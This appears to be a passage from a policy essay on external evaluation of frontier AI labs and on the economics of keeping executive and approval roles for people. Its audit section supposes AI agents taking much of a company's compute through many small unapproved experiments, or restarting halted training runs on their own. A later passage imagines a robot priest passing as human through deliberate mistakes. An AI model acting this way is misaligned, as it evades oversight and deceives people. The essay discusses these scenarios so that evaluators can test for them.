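Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the index. Without such access, outsiders currently know very little. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that evidence about automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

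METR's recent work gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

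For its larger study, METR interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal test scores and data on training. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could only disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

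Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said that METR's assessment was separate from the plan for embedded evaluators. The risk of helping others go faster is a good reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker reason to hide who approved a training run, because a competitor can't use that information to build a better model.

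### What outsiders could check

Evaluators could start with approval records for the fifty largest training runs in a year, checking who proposed each run, which alternatives the approver saw, and how long she spent on the decision. They could then interview her without an AI assistant present and ask why she rejected the second-best option. The experiments on human reviewers described in connection with California's law suggest that evaluators would learn little from a signature alone. With the company's agreement, they could also add a plausible but bad proposal to the list and see whether anyone stopped it.

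The use of computing power is harder to misdescribe than a decision, because the machines keep logs and use electricity. Anthropic can already estimate how much goes to safety. In one week of July 2026, it was about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic could presumably also report how much went to experiments that no person had individually approved. The total matters more than the size of any one experiment, because agents could allocate half of the company's computing power by starting 1,000 experiments that each used 0.05% of it, without asking for a large run.

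The last thing to check is who can stop a training run and who can restart it. OpenAI's July shutdown is evidence that its staff could stop one. Evaluators could test this with an unannounced, timed drill in which a named employee has to halt a large run without help from any agent. Afterwards, they should also check whether any agent has permission to restart the run by itself, because if one does, people can interrupt the run but don't control whether it resumes.

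## Economic models of keeping top jobs for people

Some jobs might stay with people even if machines could do them better and more cheaply, because other people want a human to do them. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In *A.I. might have what it takes to replace the C-suite*, Colvin (2023) thinks senior executives may be prime candidates too. Korinek told Colvin that machines would eventually be able to do everything a chief executive does, but that nobody knew how long this would take.

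Korinek and Juelfs doubt that nostalgic jobs are secure. These jobs would last only if customers could tell a person from a machine, still preferred the person when the machine had a better record, and had enough income to pay for human services. A robot priest might pass for a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes, and an artificial judge might be less biased than a human judge. The first condition seems especially unlikely to hold for chief executives, because most customers never meet the person who runs the company and wouldn't notice if she had become a figurehead.

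### A preference and a law

People can keep nostalgic jobs without legal protection. In Economic Innovation Group's *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek discusses work that employers could in theory have automated long ago but still give to people because customers prefer it. Bars still hire pianists, for instance, although recorded music is much cheaper.

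Suppose that having a human chief executive is worth $3 million a year to a company, because some customers and staff would otherwise leave. If an AI system would save the company $2 million a year, the owners will keep the human. If it would save $5 million, they will appoint the AI system, and a law against this would cost them $2 million a year. The law therefore changes the outcome only in companies where an AI system would save more than having a human chief executive is worth. The law could still be worthwhile if appointing an AI system harmed people whose preferences don't affect the company's profits, such as the neighbours of its factory.

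Korinek and Juelfs take a similar view of work in general. They think governments should encourage it only if it benefits others, for example through social connections or political stability, or if people underestimate how much work benefits them. In the long run, they expect society to find more efficient ways of providing those benefits. They write that it "may seem brutish" to insist that people do a job badly when machines could do it well. On this view, a ban on AI executives needs some wider benefit, such as accountability, because preserving the executives' jobs isn't enough to justify it.

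### Workers, managers and AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how AI changes the organisation of companies. In the model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become managers, or "solvers", who handle the problems workers can't solve. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, described his job similarly, saying that routine details never reached him.

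This arrangement saves the manager's time for the problems that need her. Suppose each request for help takes her half as long as a worker spends on a problem. Workers who can solve 60% of problems ask for help with the other 40%, so she has time to help five workers (5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1). If she can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 4.5 problems in the time the same six people would solve 3.9 working separately.

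Ide and Talamàs then let companies turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a worker, a manager or a business of its own. One that may only assist can answer workers' questions but can't attempt the work itself.

Total output is higher when AI is autonomous than when it may only assist people, because that restriction leaves some computing power idle. The most knowledgeable people, who are also the highest paid, earn more when AI is autonomous because they can use it for routine problems. But the least knowledgeable earn more under the restriction, because AI then helps them without competing for their jobs.

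The table applies the model's equations to an example that Ide and Talamàs plot, in which people's knowledge is evenly spread and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Pay of 1.00 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Person who can solve nothing alone | Person who knows as much as the AI | Person who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
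| AI that may only assist | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| AI that may work but not manage | 0.35 | 1.04 | 2.00 |

Assist-only AI can take the manager's place and help human workers with exceptions, but it can never be a worker. This is nearly the reverse of a ban on AI managers, which would let AI do the work with people managing it. The last row of the table extends the equations to such a ban, which Ide and Talamàs don't analyse.

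In this example, the ban helps people who know about as much as the AI, because the AI would otherwise compete with them for management jobs. It makes no difference to the most knowledgeable, who can still direct AI workers. The least knowledgeable lose, because they have to pay for a human manager's help instead of using a cheap AI manager. The ban therefore does not reduce inequality in the way that assist-only AI does.

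In the other example that Ide and Talamàs plot, the AI can solve only 42.5% of problems, and the ban would have no effect. Companies would use such a weak system as a worker but not as a manager, even without a ban. The least knowledgeable people would earn 0.27, less than before AI, while the most knowledgeable would again earn 2.00.

These figures show the direction of the effects and aren't forecasts. The model measures knowledge on a single scale and assumes there is always more work to do. If computing power became so plentiful that the work ran out, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed. The most knowledgeable people would also lose if the AI could solve every problem. A "solver" only answers questions and doesn't choose the company's goals, so Ohio's bill might not apply to an AI system that did that job.

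### Leaving the decision to a person who decides worse

A company may have a reason to let a person decide even if an AI system would make a better choice. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people put in less effort if they expect to be overruled. A manager may therefore fall "asleep at the wheel" if their findings matter only when the AI system has no answer.

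Suppose the best project for the company is worth 100 to it, and the manager's own favourite is worth 90. The AI system knows the projects half the time and then always picks the one worth 100. With one of the cost functions that Athey and colleagues use, and a manager who gets half as much from the company's favourite as from her own, she might learn about the projects 60% of the time if she has the final say, but only 40% if the AI system does. The company's average return is then:

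- If the manager decides: 0.6 × 90 from her own choices, plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 from following the AI system when only it knows, or 74.
- If the AI system decides: 0.5 × 100 from its own choices, plus 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 from following her when only she knows, or 68.

The company does better by letting the manager decide, although her choices are worse than the AI system's. If she worked just as hard without the final say, the company would get 77 by letting the AI system decide, so the whole advantage of letting her decide comes from the extra effort she makes.

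The advantage of letting the manager decide disappears once the AI system is good enough. With these numbers, that happens when the system knows the projects at least 87.5% of the time. At 95%, there would be little left for the manager to find out, and the company would get about 95 by letting the AI system decide and 93 by letting her decide.

Athey and colleagues also conclude, more oddly, that a company might deliberately use a less reliable AI system than it could afford, so that its staff stay alert. It might even choose one that recommends projects the manager dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid having to follow it. They don't test these conclusions on real companies, and a manager who discovered either tactic might well leave.

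In the model, owners have a profit motive to keep a human decision-maker, so they don't need a law requiring one. A law would also still require a human after the AI system had passed the 87.5% mark. And it would achieve little if the human were a figurehead, with no more reason to study the projects than a manager without the final say.

### What approval costs in time

People also take time to approve things, and this matters more when the rest of the work is fast. Suppose a project takes 200 days, of which human approval takes 20. If AI does the other 180 days' work 20 times faster, that part takes nine days and the whole project takes 29. The project runs 6.9 times faster instead of 20:

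1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 6.9

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on how much of the original time went on approval:

| Approval's share of the original time | Length of a 200-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 20 times |
| 1% | 11.9 days | 16.8 times |
| 5% | 19.5 days | 10.3 times |
| 10% | 29 days | 6.9 times |
| 25% | 57.5 days | 3.5 times |
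| 50% | 105 days | 1.9 times |

If people keep 10% of a project's original time for approval, the project can't run more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. With AI that works 100 times faster, a 200-day project would take 21.8 days, including 20 for approval, or two days without approval. A competitor that skipped approval could therefore finish almost eleven such projects one after another in the same 21.8 days. This adds to the pressure AI developers already feel from each other.

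The delay is worth it only if approval prevents larger losses. Suppose the finished project earns $50,000 a day, and approval lengthens the project from 10 days to 29. The delay then costs $950,000. If a serious mistake would cost $20 million, the approver has to prevent one in at least 4.75% of projects to justify the delay. If a tenth of projects contain such a mistake, she has to catch nearly half of them. The experiments on human reviewers discussed with California's law suggest that few people would manage this if they saw only the AI system's own summary.

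Companies can reduce the delay by asking for approval only before steps that are hard to reverse. If this cut approval from 10% of the project's original time to 2%, the project would take just under 14 days. A person could also review the early stages while AI carried on with the later ones, though the company would waste some work if the reviewer said no.

A company that would bear the $20 million loss itself can make this calculation without a law requiring approval. The case for compulsory approval is stronger when the loss would fall on other people, such as patients harmed by a badly designed drug, because the company might then ignore that harm when deciding whether approval is worth the delay.

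### Who gains from a reserved post

Economists use the word "rent" for income above what someone would need to be paid to do a job. Rules that limit who may do a job often create rents. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers in occupations that require a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers in occupations that don't. Kleiner and Evan Soltas later compared states with different licensing rules and found that licensing raised hourly wages by about 15% and reduced employment in the licensed occupation by about 29%.

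These figures can't be applied directly to executives, because a licence keeps out people who haven't obtained one, while a ban on AI executives would keep out only machines. The ban would be worth nothing to executives as long as AI systems did the job badly. If an AI system could do the work of a $1 million executive equally well for $50,000, the ban would be worth up to $950,000 a year to whoever got the job, at the expense of customers, shareholders or other staff.

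Reserving top jobs for people would benefit few of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts between 200,000 and 300,000 chief executives, or about 0.2% of American workers. Their median pay is a little over $200,000, roughly four times the median for all workers. A rule meant to protect people from losing their income to AI would do far more good if it covered call-centre staff, although it would also cost much more. Korinek and Juelfs prefer spreading the ownership of capital or paying benefits, which would also help people without jobs.

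Owners might also find a way to avoid the cost. Charles Elson, a corporate governance lawyer, told Colvin that American law requires a board of directors but not a chief executive. A company could leave the post empty, let an AI agent do most of the work and have the board approve the results, in which case the ban would eliminate the human job it was meant to protect.

If the post survived, it's unclear how companies would fill it. Once an AI system did most of the thinking, a candidate's knowledge would matter less. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* describes a future in which most remaining jobs depend on human contact and people get them through relationships, because "everyone knows everything anyway". A well-paid post that almost anyone could fill would attract many applicants, and the owners' friends and relatives would have an advantage.

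However, high pay in such a post might not be pure rent. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) models people whose work means less to them once they know a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay these people more to make up for the loss. An executive who suspected her job existed only because a statute required it might feel the same way, so the law could protect her salary but not much of what she valued in the job.

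Gans's model also contains a possible argument for a ban. A developer may profit from publicly demonstrating a machine before selling it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less valuable. Developing a machine can therefore be profitable even if it leaves society worse off. A developer that couldn't sell AI executives would presumably have less reason to demonstrate them.

### Who learns to lead

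A law that reserves senior posts for people works only if some people are able to fill them. Managers mostly learn the job by doing junior work. Asriyan and Reichardt (2026) point out that such work is valuable partly for the experience it gives, so automating it may interrupt the training of people who would later do harder jobs.

Companies appear to be hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers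 show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

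Lambert and Schindler are among the economists who attribute the decline to remote work instead. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and a company may be reluctant to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler supplied, and still found a gap.

Dominski and colleagues also used a national survey to test whether remote work explained the decline in young workers. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI. Controlling for the change in remote work since 2023 made almost no difference, but controlling for how common remote work was to begin with removed up to half of the decline. Remote work may therefore explain part of the decline but probably not all of it. Either remote work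 or AI would leave companies with fewer trainees, but bringing people back to the office would help only with the part of the decline caused by remote work.

It's less certain that the missing trainees would have become leaders. Dominski and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from office support and customer service, and from young people without a college degree. Technical occupations contributed little. Some executives started in office support or customer service, but most large companies recruit their future managers elsewhere.

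The fall in trainee numbers alone is also not very worrying for the top posts, because a company that takes on 81 trainees instead of 100 still has plenty of candidates for one chief executive's job in twenty years. It matters more whether those 81 people get to make decisions and learn from their mistakes. Ide and Talamàs cite mixed evidence on this. A survey of lawyers who work on mergers found that AI had taken over document review and left junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. But a study of investment banks found that junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks they used to share.

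In a 2025 paper, Enrique Ide models how knowledge passes from one generation to the next. Beginners in the model learn by working alongside experts. When AI lets experts do without beginners, output rises at once, but the next generation of experts knows less. Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could reduce America's long-run growth in income per person by between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points a year. At 0.35 points, income per person would be about 10% lower after 30 years than otherwise. The estimate assumes that people have to learn from experts in person, but AI tutors might replace some of that learning.

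Reserving the top posts could make the shortage of experienced people more serious. A company with no suitable human candidate for chief executive would be unable to appoint an AI system instead. It might have to choose someone who had never run anything without AI and would be unlikely to notice when the AI's advice was wrong. A reservation could also encourage training, because ambitious people would know that the top jobs were still open to them. But those jobs might be decades away, and the company that paid for the training could lose the trainee to a competitor.

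A company that wanted capable human leaders could protect some junior work instead. It could ask trainees to decide a share of real cases before seeing the AI system's recommendation, and then go through the differences with a senior colleague. This would be slower and produce some mistakes, so it would make sense to start with decisions that are easy to reverse.

A legislature could go further and require experience for the top posts themselves. American pilots, for example, generally need 1,500 hours of flying before they can work for an airline. Such a rule would give companies a reason to keep training people and make it harder to appoint a figurehead who doesn't understand the work. But it would also limit how many people could compete for the posts, as licences do, and so raise the pay of those who already qualify.
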